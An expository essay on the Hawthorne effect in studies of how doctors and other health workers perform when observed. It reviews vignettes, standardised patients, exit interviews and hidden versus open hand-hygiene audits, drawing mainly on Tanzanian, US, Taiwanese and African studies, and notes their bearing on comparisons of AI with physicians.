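# Hawthorne effects in clinician performance studies: how doctors perform when they know they are assessed, and what this means for comparing AI with physicians

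## What a test of doctors measures

Researchers measure how well doctors work by testing them, watching them, questioning their patients or reading their notes. In most such studies the doctors know they are being assessed, which sometimes changes how they behave. This change is usually called the Hawthorne effect, and it makes scores hard to interpret. A score of 60%, for example, may reflect the best work a doctor can do or the doctor's usual work. It may also understate both, if the test is very unlike a consultation. Researchers in medical education and health economics have long faced this problem, and it also affects studies that compare AI systems with physicians.

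Rethans, Norcini and colleagues (2002), in *The relationship between competence and performance*, defined competence as what doctors do in testing situations and performance as what they do in practice. In their model, performance depends on competence, the doctor's own circumstances, such as health and relationships, and the system around the doctor, such as facilities and time. The difference between the care a clinician is able to give and the care they actually give is called the know-do gap.

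### One patient, six instruments

Suppose a 45-year-old man tells a doctor that he has recently had chest pains. The cause is angina, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented this case in two ways to clinicians in village clinics and township health centres in rural Sichuan, China.

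The first was a vignette, a described or acted case that the clinician knows to be a test. Two researchers came to the clinic openly. One played the patient, and the other introduced the case and wrote down what the clinician asked, ordered, diagnosed and prescribed. The team then compared these notes with a list of 25 recommended questions and examinations, ten of them essential. The checklist score is the share of items that a clinician completes. In many vignettes, the clinician describes the physical examination instead of performing it. *Using the Hawthorne effect to examine the gap* (Leonard and Masatu, 2008) describes a version in which a doctor says "I would take the patient's temperature" and the actor supplies a number. Leonard and Masatu point out that this is a weakness, because some doctors may describe a procedure well and carry it out badly.

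An announced standardised patient removes part of that weakness. A standardised patient is a person trained to present the same scripted case to every clinician. The script in *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers* for a chest-pain case in urban China included a background story, an opening statement, an illness history in question-and-answer form, and the examinations and treatments that might come up. When the patient is announced, the doctor knows he is an actor but still has to take his pulse and listen to his chest. The score therefore covers skill as well as knowledge, although it still reflects how doctors perform when they know they are being assessed.

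Meng and colleagues' second method was the unannounced, or incognito, standardised patient. The clinicians had agreed to a visit at some point in the following six months. About a month after the vignettes an actor walked in as an ordinary patient, carrying a recorder, and answered a questionnaire about the consultation as soon as he left. In 94 matched comparisons the clinicians completed 40% of the essential items in the vignette and 33% with the incognito patient. Among those who gave any drug, 37% chose a correct one in the vignette and 15% in the visit. Diagnosis showed no such drop: 17% named angina in the vignette and 20% in the visit, a difference well within chance. So the same clinicians, on the same case, had a wide know-do gap in prescribing and none in diagnosis, where they had little knowledge to leave unused. (A vignette and a visit differ in more than the clinician's awareness,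 so the whole gap cannot go down to the Hawthorne effect.)

In direct observation, a researcher sits in on consultations with real patients rather than actors and fills in a checklist. A patient with chest pain may not come in that day, and if one does, nobody in the room knows for certain what is wrong with him. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, make this their main argument for scripted cases. An observer can count the questions asked, minutes spent and antibiotics prescribed, but without knowing the disease cannot tell whether more of any of them would have been better. Real patients also choose their doctors, so if the sickest go to the best-trained ones, differences in the doctors' results will partly reflect differences in their patients.

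In an exit interview, a researcher waits outside and asks the patient what the doctor did, such as whether the doctor asked how long the pain had lasted or listened to the patient's chest. Because the doctor need not know during the consultation that anyone will ask, exit interviews can help reconstruct unobserved work. The results depend on what patients remember and which patients agree to talk.

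The medical record is the cheapest source and in some ways the most misleading. It omits any question the doctor asked but did not write down. Worse, it contains only the doctor's diagnosis, which may be wrong. Kwan and colleagues mention clinicians in Nairobi who mistook a simulated heart attack for pneumonia, gave no aspirin and prescribed antibiotics. An auditor reading the notes would find a pneumonia treated with antibiotics and would probably judge the care acceptable.

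Kwan and colleagues report that researchers regard the standardised patient as a gold standard. Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, disagree. They reviewed 13 studies that directly compared methods in low- and middle-income countries, along with eight earlier reviews, and concluded that no method was clearly superior and that each may capture a different aspect of care. The two positions are compatible if the question is narrow enough. The incognito patient has the strongest claim to be the gold standard for measuring what a doctor does in a single ordinary visit for a known condition. It is the wrong instrument for measuring what the doctor could do, because researchers can't tell from a poor visit whether the doctor lacked knowledge or effort.

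### The factory that gave the effect its name

In 1924 the US National Research Council began experiments at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric telephone equipment factory near Chicago, to find out whether better lighting made workers more productive. According to the story later told in textbooks, output rose each time the experimenters changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it. Further experiments, including some on rest breaks and working hours, ran until 1932, and readers concluded from these too that people work harder when someone studies them. The phrase "Hawthorne effect" first appeared in a 1953 methodology textbook, according to *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014).

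Nobody had properly analysed the Hawthorne lighting data, and historians thought them lost. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced them to archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The factory changed its lamps on Sundays, when it was closed, so every new level of light began on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, and just as much on Mondays without a lighting change, because Saturday output was always very low. Output also climbed in two other rooms after the experimenters had stopped altering the light there.

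Levitt and List found only faint signs of a Hawthorne effect in the illumination experiments. Output ran 3 to 4% above its earlier level while experiments were under way, but the difference vanished once they allowed for month-to-month changes in each room's output. Workers seemed to respond a little more to changes in the lamps than to changes in daylight, which no experimenter controlled, but a typical change in the lamps moved output by less than 1%. Levitt and List called the familiar accounts "entirely fictional" but allowed that there might be a subtler effect. A historical review quoted by the ergonomics site Ergoweb disputes their handling of the illumination experiment. The later factory experiments are no better as evidence, because managers changed other things while the researchers were watching.

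The Hawthorne factory studies give no reason to expect doctors to change their behavior when watched, but they don't rule it out either. Evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere.

### Three effects under one name

McCambridge and colleagues found 19 studies, up to January 2012, that had set out to measure a Hawthorne effect on behaviour. Some measured the effect of being watched, some the effect of answering questions about one's own behaviour, and some the effect of simply knowing one was in a study.

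Their review has a clinical example of each. Ten paediatricians gave antibiotics in 17% of viral cases when researchers audio-taped the consultations, and in 46% when they did not. The doctors believed the study was about communication, so they were not trying to improve a prescribing score, but McCambridge and colleagues thought the way the data were gathered had probably biased the comparison. General practitioners who filled in a questionnaire about an older patient's mental health recorded a problem in 7 of 41 cases, about the same proportion as the 10 of 53 recorded without the questionnaire. Obstetricians who knew their accuracy was being studied estimated a baby's weight to within 10% about 68% of the time, and so did those in a period before the study.

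The distinction matters in study design because the remedies differ. Hiding the observer does not undo the effect of a questionnaire that has already set the doctor thinking. Studies can also be designed to separate these effects. König, Pasko and colleagues (2024), in *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity*, recruited 252 American adults who already wore or carried a step counter, and compared their steps in the two weeks before they joined with the two weeks after. Since participants already had the device, only the researchers' interest was new. Daily steps did not change. Walking is different from practising medicine, and a survey two weeks away is weak scrutiny, but the design shows how much of a supposed observer effect might come from the measuring device instead.

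McCambridge and colleagues found at least some statistically significant effect in 12 of the 19 studies and clearly none in five. The other two were too small to tell. Fourteen studies had yes-or-no outcomes that the reviewers could pool, and their combined odds ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one of 1.17 would raise the frequency of a behaviour from 50% to about 54%. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results exceeds chance, was 93%, so the studies were not all measuring the same quantity.

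| Studies pooled | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 1.17 | 1.06 to 1.30 |
| Five randomised trials | 1.06 | 0.98 to 1.14 |
| Six studies of answering questions | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.15 |
| Eight studies of being observed or studied | 1.21 | 1.03 to 1.41 |

Being observed had more effect than being questioned, which gives some support to the ordinary meaning of the term. But none of the randomised trials concerned clinicians treating patients. The clinical evidence came mostly from before-and-after comparisons, where other things may have changed as well, and the three studies of health professionals that had control groups found no effect. *Impact of hawthorne effect on healthcare professionals* (Choi, Jung and Grantcharov, 2019) later found a change in behaviour in 18 of 23 studies, and in 8 of the 13 that covered only physicians. Counting positive studies reveals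 little about the size of the effect, however, and cannot show whether a particular score is inflated by two points or by twenty. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect" and wanted researchers to stop using the term without saying which effect they meant.

*The Hawthorne Effect* (McCarney, Warner and colleagues, 2007) is cited as randomised proof of the phenomenon, but its subjects were patients, not doctors. It studied 176 people in and around London with mild to moderate dementia who were taking part in a trial of the herbal extract ginkgo. Half were randomly assigned to full assessments at home at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a short assessment at the start and a full one at six months. At the end, the closely followed group did better by about two points on a 70-point test of cognition (95% confidence interval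 0.1 to 3.9). They also rated their own quality of life as worse, while their carers' ratings showed no difference.

The trial compared more assessment with less, and had no unobserved group, since every participant knew they were in a trial. Practice at the test may explain some of the gain. McCarney and colleagues changed the word lists between visits to limit this but could not rule it out, and they doubted that being in a study had improved anyone's cognition. More participants in the closely followed group also deviated from their visit schedule (26 of 88, compared with 12 of 88). The trial suggests that dementia researchers should be careful about how often they test patients, but it doesn't provide a figure for adjusting doctors' scores.

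### When observation should raise a score

Leonard and Masatu used the arrival of an observer in Tanzanian clinics to measure the know-do gap. Their reasoning gives two conditions for expecting a Hawthorne effect at all.

Observation can improve a doctor's performance only if the doctor is capable of more than they usually do. Being watched can make a doctor try harder, but it can't quickly teach them medicine. If a doctor knows nine of the ten essential questions about chest pain but usually asks six, observation can add at most three. It can add none if the doctor already asks all nine or knows only six. Equipment also limits improvement. None of the 103 village clinics in the Sichuan study had an electrocardiograph, so doctors there could not have recorded a heart tracing even when observed. A small observer effect is therefore ambiguous, because both excellent doctors and ignorant ones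 would show it.

The other condition is that more effort improves what is being scored. It clearly improves a checklist score, because each further question earns credit. It may not improve an estimate of a baby's weight, which would fit the obstetricians' lack of improvement. The effect on laboratory tests is even harder to predict, since a conscientious doctor under scrutiny might order more to avoid being careless or fewer to avoid padding the bill. The paediatricians' improvement, if it was real, was that they prescribed less.

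Even when both conditions hold, the doctor may not react. Leonard and Masatu suspected that the effect they found depended on the observer being a fellow doctor, whose opinion counted. An observed score therefore shows that a doctor can do at least this well, but the doctor may still be holding something back. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Evans, a World Bank economist, who suggested that watching professionals may at least reveal the upper limit of what they know.

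## Measuring what an observer changes

To measure how much an observer changes a doctor's work, a researcher has to know what the doctor does when no observer is there. Medical records leave out too much to show this, so Leonard and Masatu asked patients what their doctors had done.

### The observed doctor and the colleague next door

In 2005 their team collected exit interviews at 11 health facilities in the city of Arusha, using the same checklists an observer inside the consulting room would have filled in. The team used separate checklists for fever, cough and diarrhoea, and a more general one for everything else.

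On arrival, a doctor from the research team sat in one consulting room and watched. The interviews covered patients who had seen the observed doctor before the team arrived as well as those who came after. Of the 320 patients interviewed, 211 had seen one of the 12 observed doctors, with an average of about six patients per doctor before the observer arrived and 11 after. The other patients had seen unobserved colleagues at the same facilities.

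The observed doctor is compared with colleagues at the same facility because a research team's arrival changes more than one thing. Strangers are in the building, the staff talk about them, and it gets later in the morning. Everyone at the facility shares those changes, but only one doctor has an observer in the room. If the colleagues had improved too, the shared changes would have been the cause. The team chose at random which doctor to observe, so it could not have picked the most motivated one.

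*Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect* (Leonard and Masatu, 2006) reports that, by the patients' account, the quality of care was steady before the team arrived, rose by 13 percentage points when it arrived and then declined. Between the 10th and 15th consultations, care began to resemble what the doctors had provided before the team came. The unobserved colleagues showed no significant change.

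Leonard and Masatu attribute the decline to the observer's lack of feedback. The team had also told the doctors that the research would not affect them in any way, so after an hour or two of silence a doctor might reasonably stop making an extra effort for him.

The decline is also evidence against patient recall as the explanation for the jump in the interviews. A patient who finds two doctors in the room may pay closer attention or feel that the examination was thorough, and either would produce a jump even if the doctor had changed nothing. But that bias should have lasted as long as the observer was present, and the answers were back to about where they had started by the 15th patient, when the observer was still in the room. Tiredness could explain the decline but not the jump, and colleagues working the same hours showed no such decline.

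Because the effect of observation fades, the same doctors' average score falls the longer the observer stays. Suppose, for illustration, that observation adds 13 points to the first consultation and one point less to each one after that, until it adds nothing. The average is then 11 points too high over the first five consultations, about six points too high over 15, and about three over 30.

### Eighty clinicians and no baseline

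Twelve doctors is a very small sample. Leonard and Masatu also had older data from visits to 39 facilities in the Arusha region between October 2001 and March 2003, when observers recorded over 1,100 consultations by 80 clinicians. These data included no exit interviews, so there was no record of what the clinicians did before anyone watched them.

They instead measured the observer's effect by how it fades. If scrutiny is highest at the first consultation and weakens with each later one, a clinician's early consultations should score better than the later ones. Their regression controlled for the patient's characteristics, the type of illness and the fact that doctors do some checklist items more often than others. Scores did fall, and for clinicians in public facilities the published coefficients imply a drop of roughly six percentage points over ten consultations, which is very unlikely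 to be due to chance.

This evidence is broader than the 2005 study but harder to interpret. It includes no data on unobserved colleagues, so it can't distinguish a clinician who is tired from one who has got used to the observer. It is reassuring mainly because the smaller 2005 study, which could distinguish the two, found no decline among unobserved colleagues.

For facilities with little local control over staff and money, the 2008 working paper reports a larger fall in physical examinations, about 20 percentage points over ten consultations, and derives from it a 38-point drop in the chance of a correct diagnosis. The calculation seems to treat the coefficients of a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, as percentages. Converting them to percentages puts the fall in examinations nearer eight points. Leonard and Masatu expected the true effect on diagnosis to be much smaller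 than 38 points, because most patients with malaria symptoms have malaria, so a doctor who makes no effort will usually guess right.

### From a jump to a gap

What does a jump of this kind reveal about the know-do gap? Leonard and Masatu answer with a simple model, which they kept when the paper became a journal article in 2010:

q = λ(s) × θ

Here θ is the best care the doctor can give, q is the care the doctor actually gives, and s is the level of professional scrutiny. The function λ(s) is the fraction of their best care that doctors choose to deliver. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with s. An observer changes s, and therefore λ(s), but not θ.

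The model also assumes that scrutiny has diminishing returns, so a researcher's presence should improve a doctor's performance less if superiors already check the work than if nobody does. The size of the improvement therefore suggests how closely the doctor's work is normally checked.

Suppose a doctor normally completes 50% of the checklist and completes 60% under observation. Leonard and Masatu assume that every doctor works at full ability when the observer first arrives (λ = 1). This doctor's best would then be 60%, the usual effort would be five sixths of that, and the know-do gap would be ten percentage points, equal to the increase under observation.

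Nothing in the data tests that assumption. The observer is a passive stranger with no power over the doctor, so his presence probably doesn't draw out the doctor's full effort. If the doctor gives only 80% of his best while watched, the observed 60 implies a best of 75, and the gap is 25 points.

| Share of best effort under observation | Best possible score (θ) | Usual share of best effort | Know-do gap |
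|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 83% | 10 points |
| 90% | 67% | 75% | 17 points |
| 80% | 75% | 67% | 25 points |

Every row fits the same two observed scores. If s₀ is the usual scrutiny and s₁ is the scrutiny with an observer, the jump is [λ(s₁) − λ(s₀)]θ and the gap is [1 − λ(s₀)]θ. The gap minus the jump is [1 − λ(s₁)]θ, the effort the doctor still holds back while watched. That can be zero but never negative, so the gap is at least as large as the jump. Dividing 60 by 50 shows that the doctor works 1.2 times as hard under observation, but those two scores alone don't determine θ. A researcher needs another instrument to measure θ, such as a vignette, on which most doctors do far more than they do with their own patients.

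The true jump is a lower bound, but an estimate of it from a dozen doctors may be too high by chance, possibly even higher than the full effect.

### Who reacts, and in which direction

Doctors in public facilities reacted most to being observed. Leonard and Masatu compared the four consultations before the observing team arrived with the four after, at nine of the 2005 facilities. Their probit estimates, converted to percentages, imply that public-sector doctors completed about 49% of items when unobserved and 61% when observed. At private, church and other non-public facilities, the figures were about 64% and 66%.

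Leonard and Masatu conclude that the non-public doctors were already working near their limit, and attribute this to supervision by people with the power to act on what they find. Every facility had a supervisor on paper, but one doctor described typical visits in which the supervisor stayed in his car and had the logbooks brought out for signature. A supervisor who can neither dismiss a bad doctor nor reward a good one has little reason to go inside. To test their explanation, Leonard and Masatu scored each facility on how much control its head had over hiring, firing, pay and spending. Doctors at facilities with more local control reacted less to being observed, but the score explained the results no better than simply dividing facilities into public and non-public.

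In the 2005 data, which include only three public facilities, the difference in reaction between public and private facilities is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 2001–2003 data support a difference more strongly, with a fall of about six points over ten consultations in public facilities and only about one point elsewhere.

The difference is better established than the explanation for it. The model assumes every doctor has the same λ function, so a small reaction can only mean that scrutiny was already high. But real doctors may also differ in how much they care what a visiting colleague thinks, and an indifferent doctor would hardly react even if scrutiny was normally low. The non-public doctors' higher starting scores support Leonard and Masatu's reading, because indifference alone would give them no particular reason to start 15 points ahead.

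Those doctors did respond to being observed. In facilities with more local control, clinicians asked more history questions when the observer first arrived, but they did not examine patients more. In the same team's vignettes, clinicians who carried out more of the recommended examinations were more likely to reach the right diagnosis, but those who asked more of the recommended questions were not. So an observer can raise a checklist score by prompting extra questions that do little for the patient.

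Laboratory tests, where more is not clearly better, gave a different result. In three of the organisations, doctors ordered more tests when the observer was new and fewer the longer he stayed. In another, they ordered fewer at first and more later, while their checklist scores did not change significantly.

Doctors on the research team had already noticed that this organisation ordered tests that patients' symptoms did not call for. After the fieldwork, but before analysing the results, the team raised this with the head of one of the organisation's facilities. He said the organisation had asked its doctors to test more because many of its patients rarely saw a doctor, and a urine or blood test might reveal an undetected condition. The team replied that patients were paying for these tests and probably believed their symptoms required them. He agreed that the policy should be reconsidered.

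Leonard and Masatu take the drop in testing as a sign that the doctors were uneasy about the policy. On this view, scrutiny moves doctors towards what they think a colleague would approve of, and the direction of the change is informative even when no one knows the right number of tests. The organisation supplied only 63 of the observed consultations, and the estimate is barely significant at the 5% level in a comparison of six organisations, so I would be wary of it on its own. I find it more believable because the team had suspicions before it saw the result.

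### Why a later study found a smaller effect

A 13-point rise from a base of about 50% means that patients received roughly a quarter more recommended care. The next estimate from Arusha was far lower. *Generosity and Prosocial Behavior in Healthcare Provision* (Brock, Lange and Leonard, 2016) found that clinicians gave 3 percent better care when a peer observed them, which is only 1.5 points if it means 3 percent of a score near 50%.

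*Social Preferences Among Clinicians in Tanzania*, Brock's 2011 doctoral dissertation, appears to describe the same fieldwork, which covered 104 clinicians and 4,512 patients between 2008 and 2010. After an initial visit to obtain consent, the team visited each clinician unannounced on seven to nine days over about three weeks and interviewed every patient seen in a four-hour window. On one of those days, normally the second, a medical professional from the team also sat in. In Arusha, the reception nurse assigns patients to doctors, so clinicians had little chance to attract easier cases.

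The observer effect fades during a session, but this explains little of the difference. The figures work out to five or six patients per clinician per visit, and in the 2005 study most of the effect remained after that many consultations.

The baseline is a better explanation. Before the observer sat down, these clinicians had agreed to take part in a study, and interviewers had usually been outside their door on an earlier day. In the scrutiny model, s₀ was already higher, so the observer had less to add. The baseline in the 2005 comparison was patients the doctors had seen before the team reached the facility. Chance probably played a part as well, since a striking result from 12 doctors is more likely to be too high than too low. The two figures also measure slightly different effects. The 13 points are the effect of a stranger walking in on a doctor's ordinary morning, while the 3 percent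 is the effect of putting an observer in the room when clinicians already know that researchers are checking on them.

Brock and colleagues also tested encouragement. A local doctor visited each clinician, said that the work was important, urged the clinician to do better and explained that he would be measuring their effort over the coming weeks. Six weeks later, care was 8 percent better than at the start. In a blog post, Leonard, in *Getting Beyond Intrinsic Motivation in Service Provision*, adds that the visit had no measurable effect straight away. The improvement came as the interviewers kept returning. (He gives the gain as eight percentage points, where the published abstract has 8 percent, and on a base of 50% the first is twice the second.)

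Encouragement therefore improved performance more than observation did, which counts against the assumption that an observer brings out a doctor's best. If the observed clinicians had already been working at full ability, encouragement could not have added anything. The visits may have reminded some clinicians of items they had forgotten, which would raise θ as well as λ. Still, it is hard to treat the improvement under observation as the whole know-do gap.

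The same study compared generous clinicians with others, using a laboratory game in which each clinician received a sum of money and decided how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The generous clinicians gave their patients 8 percent better care in ordinary work, but they responded to a peer's scrutiny and encouragement just as the others did.

### When the change lasts

The 2005 effect was gone within a morning, but Leonard and Masatu (2017), in *Changing health care provider performance through measurement*, report one that lasted much longer. Over ten weeks, 96 clinicians received information, encouragement and repeated visits from a team that measured how closely they followed protocol. They got no training, equipment, supplies or money. Their care improved during the study. The team measured 45 of them again 18 months after it ended, and their care was still five percentage points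 better.

It is doubtful that this is a Hawthorne effect, because nobody was watching for most of those 18 months. Leonard and Masatu think that repeated measurement by outside peers reminded clinicians of what others expected, and some clinicians may have formed better habits. In 2005, the silent observer asked for nothing, and doctors went back to their usual ways, whereas the later team told clinicians what it hoped to see and returned repeatedly. The five-point figure comes from fewer than half of the original group, and it is too high if the clinicians who had slipped back were harder to find again.

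The lasting gain complicates efforts to measure doctors' ordinary performance. Repeated visits should weaken doctors' reaction to the observer as he becomes familiar. But if the visits also include encouragement or feedback, they may raise the ordinary performance that the study set out to record.

### How far the Arusha results reach

Exit interviews are also a form of scrutiny if doctors know about them. Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, examined whether they changed practice during a Tanzanian trial on malaria treatment. On interview days, health workers were 27% less likely to prescribe a malaria drug without a reported test result, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Health workers also recorded about two more consultations on those days. Leurent and colleagues considered the evidence for better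 practice modest. If interviewers had a similar influence in Arusha, the "unobserved" scores there were slightly too high, and the observer's true effect was somewhat larger than estimated.

Errors in patients' memories matter more for measuring the level of care than for measuring how it changes when an observer arrives. Leonard and Masatu found that observers' and patients' accounts of the same consultation correlated well, but two accounts can correlate well even if one is always higher. In all six organisations with both kinds of data, patients' reports gave a higher average score than observers' reports (50% against 41% in the public sector, for instance). The two sets of data come from different years and partly different facilities, so the gap may reflect better care in the city. If patients do overstate what their doctors did, the error largely cancels when researchers compare the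 same doctor's patients before and after the observer arrives.

Many of the people called doctors in these studies would not have that title elsewhere. Clinical officers had secondary schooling and two years of medical training, while clinical assistants had primary schooling and three years. Only the medical officers had five years of university-level medical education. The 2001–2003 sample also included nurses who diagnosed patients because no one else was available. Staff with less training may have more reason to impress a visiting doctor, or they may have less unused knowledge to draw on when one is watching. The Arusha data are not enough to tell which is true.

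The work also comes from one region and a small group of researchers, and the 2016 and 2017 studies probably share much of their fieldwork. The direction of the effect is well supported in that region, but its size ranges from a point or two to 13, depending on how many patients the doctor has already seen under observation and how much the doctor already knew about the study.

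## Judging how large the effect is in a given setting

Outside Tanzania, estimates of the observer's effect vary even more widely. Family doctors in Ohio hardly seemed to react to an observer, while nurses in a Taiwanese hospital cleaned their hands 30 percentage points more often when they knew someone was counting. There is no standard figure to subtract from an observed score, but a reader can often tell from the setting whether to expect a large or small effect.

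### A nurse in the corner

*The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients* (Goodwin, Stange and colleagues, 2017) is the largest study of the effect among US family doctors. Research nurses sat in on 4,454 visits to 138 doctors in north-east Ohio. *Illuminating the ‘Black Box’* (Stange, Zyzanski and colleagues, 1998) had already described these visits, which date from the 1990s. A nurse observed each doctor on two days about four months apart, for roughly 16 visits a day. For each 15 seconds of a visit, the nurse recorded what was happening, using 20 categories such as history taking and physical examination.

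Visits lasted 10.0 minutes on average on the first day and 9.0 on the second, after adjustment for differences between patients. History taking accounted for most of the extra time (6.5 minutes against 5.9). Doctors also spent slightly more time on examining patients, planning treatment and structuring the conversation, but not on health education or answering questions. Goodwin and colleagues thought they would expect this pattern if doctors were trying to be more thorough in front of a stranger.

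The medical records showed no such difference. The team compared notes from 242 patients' observed visits with notes from the same patients' previous visits. They found no significant difference in any of eight features, including prescriptions, referrals, the number of problems addressed and the extent of the examination. Doctors prescribed a drug in 63% of the observed visits and 60% of the earlier ones.

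The team also asked the doctors, patients and nurses whether the nurse had affected behavior. Of the 128 doctors who answered, 55% said the nurse had not changed what they did, 37% said slightly, and the rest said moderately or quite a bit. Among patients, 74% reported no effect on what they themselves said or did. Patients who were in poorer health, had less education or were not white were more likely to report an effect. The nurses noticed a change in only 17% of the doctors.

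Goodwin and colleagues concluded that the observer had little effect on most visits. At least one paper comparing AI with physicians cites this conclusion, so it matters how well the evidence supports it.

The comparison between days is the most informative part, but because a nurse was present on both, it can detect only the part of the effect that wore off in between. If doctors had made the same extra effort on both days, the visits would have been equally long and the effect would have looked like zero. The one-minute difference is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate, provided nothing else shortened the later visits. Averaging over a whole day could also hide a brief reaction like the one in Arusha. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that future studies might discard each doctor's first few visits.

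The record comparison included unobserved visits, but it was too small and too crude to rule out much. The prescribing result is compatible with anything from about 6 points less prescribing under observation to 12 points more, a range calculated from the published p-value. The records used a five-step scale for history taking, from "none" to "comprehensive", so a doctor could ask several more questions without moving up a step.

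Self-reports have a different problem, which is that a doctor may not notice asking an extra question or may not want to admit it. The nurses were even less able to judge, because they had never seen these doctors work unobserved.

The researchers also designed the study to keep the effect small. The nurses sat in the least obtrusive corner and watched consecutive visits, and the team told the doctors only that it was studying the content of family practice. Goodwin and colleagues limit their findings to studies that take similar precautions, and add that people who agreed to take part may have been those least bothered by an observer. Their evidence makes a large disruption of ordinary visits unlikely under those conditions, but it provides little information about how doctors perform when they know an examiner is scoring their diagnoses.

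### Open and hidden observers on the same wards

Hand hygiene allows a more direct comparison, because a hospital can count the same act with and without the staff's knowledge. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, did this at a teaching hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Thirty-eight open observers, mostly nurses, carried out the usual audits. Another 93 observers, mostly medical students and all students on placement, watched secretly, used a simple code to memorise what they saw, and wrote it down afterwards. Both groups had almost the same training and passed the same test.

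Wu and colleagues matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, location and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that called for it when they were observed openly, and on 55% when the observer was hidden. The gap, 24 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures, varied widely within the hospital.

| Staff or location | Open observer | Hidden observer | Difference in points |
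|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% | 11 |
| Wards | 78% | 50% | 28 |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% | 41 |

Subtracting the average gap of 24 points from every audit result would not have corrected the hospital's figures, even though they covered only one behaviour over 15 months. The physicians' rate would have fallen from 68% to 44%, well below the 57% that the hidden observers recorded. The outpatient clinics' rate would have fallen from 65% to 41%, still well above the hidden observers' 24%.

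Observation also reversed the ranking of nurses and physicians. Nurses were 16 points ahead in the open audits and three points behind in the hidden ones. An infection-control team relying on the open audits would have wrongly prioritized physicians for training.

The comparison matched occupations and places but not individuals, so the two sets of observers may have watched different people. The difference between nurses and physicians may also partly reflect who was watching. Nurses did most of the open audits, and people may care more about the opinion of their own profession. The hidden observers were often medical students, and a doctor leading a ward round may want to set students a good example, which would raise the physicians' score under hidden observation and shrink their gap. Still, Wu and colleagues cite an earlier hospital study that also found a larger gap for nurses (41 points)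 than for physicians (19 points).

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring*, measured hand cleaning with dispensers that reported every use over Wi-Fi, rather than with hidden observers. In a German intensive care unit, a trained student openly watched two rooms on ten mornings and saw staff clean their hands on 70% of the occasions that called for it. Rahe and colleagues used dispenser counts from other mornings to estimate that the rate without an observer was about 53%. Their published averages suggest it was lower, about 47%, because the dispensers recorded 2.6 uses per patient per hour without the student, a third fewer than the 3.9 recorded with the student present.

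### One figure from two studies

Two findings from research on health workers in Africa are easy to confuse because both are differences of 16.4 percentage points. In their review of methods, Aujla and colleagues quote a figure from Benin for the median difference between direct observation and standardised patients. A study of community health workers in Kenya reports a difference in treatment errors.

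The Kenyan study is Rowe, Olewe and colleagues (2006), *The influence of observation and setting on community health workers' practices*. It followed 103 village volunteers whom the charity CARE had trained to treat young children. The researchers assessed each volunteer for a day at the district hospital and compared the results with the volunteer's village registers from the previous 90 days. An error meant omitting at least one treatment that the volunteer's own findings called for. Volunteers made errors with 34.3% of children in the hospital and 50.7% in the villages, a difference of 16.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 25.6).

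The researchers observed the volunteers only in the hospital, so they could not separate the effect of observation from that of the setting. The volunteers may have expected a better supply of drugs there, or worked better in a well-lit room. They were also out of practice, averaging 2.5 recorded consultations a month in their villages. Because the measure did not penalise unnecessary treatment, a nervous volunteer could also improve the score by prescribing more.

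Knowing about the assessment may have affected health workers nearly as much as being watched. Compared with the villages, errors were 17.4 points lower in the outpatient department, where an observer documented each consultation, and 14.7 points lower on the inpatient wards, where staff only supervised the exercise. But the hospital setting itself could explain both results.

For *Evaluating health worker performance in Benin using the simulated client method* (2012), Rowe, Onikpo and colleagues sent women with healthy children to 54 health facilities, where the women described a fever and mentioned diarrhoea only if asked. Over the following weeks, a second team openly observed 185 consultations with real patients at the same group of facilities. Across 25 measures of care, the median difference was 16.4 points in favour of open observation. Differences on individual measures ranged from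 1.7 points in favour of the simulated visits to 61.1 points in favour of open observation.

The match with Kenya is a coincidence, because the Kenya figure is the change in a single error rate and the Benin figure is the median of 25 differences. The Benin figure is also probably too high. Only 24 of the 89 health workers appeared in both surveys, and the median difference among them was 7.8 points. The scripted case was also harder than a typical real one, because more than half of the real carers of children with diarrhoea mentioned it without prompting. Leaving out the diarrhoea measures lowers the overall median to 12.9 points.

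Part of the confusion arose because a coding error left the Benin study out of the original review, and Aujla, Chen and colleagues (2021) added it later in a *Corrigendum to* their review. There they give the 7.8-point figure and warn that patients and health workers differed between the two surveys. The review's passage on the Hawthorne effect includes only the 16.4 figure. The smaller figure is the better choice for a single number from Benin, though it is based on just 95 consultations.

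### When the records show almost nothing

Two other African studies found much smaller effects, and both relied on what health workers wrote down. Leurent and colleagues had interviewers question patients outside 18 Tanzanian facilities on two randomly chosen days a week, and compared 19,579 register entries from days with and without interviews. Health workers recorded a malaria test result for 20.6% of patients on interview days and 18.4% on other days. Among patients without a recorded test, malaria drug prescriptions were 27% lower on interview days, but this was a drop of less than one percentage point because only 2.6% of these patients were prescribed the drugs on other days.

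A small effect is unsurprising here. The interviewers were local people without medical training and stayed outside the room. The health workers also knew that the team would photograph their registers whether or not an interviewer came, so the study compared more scrutiny with less, rather than with none.

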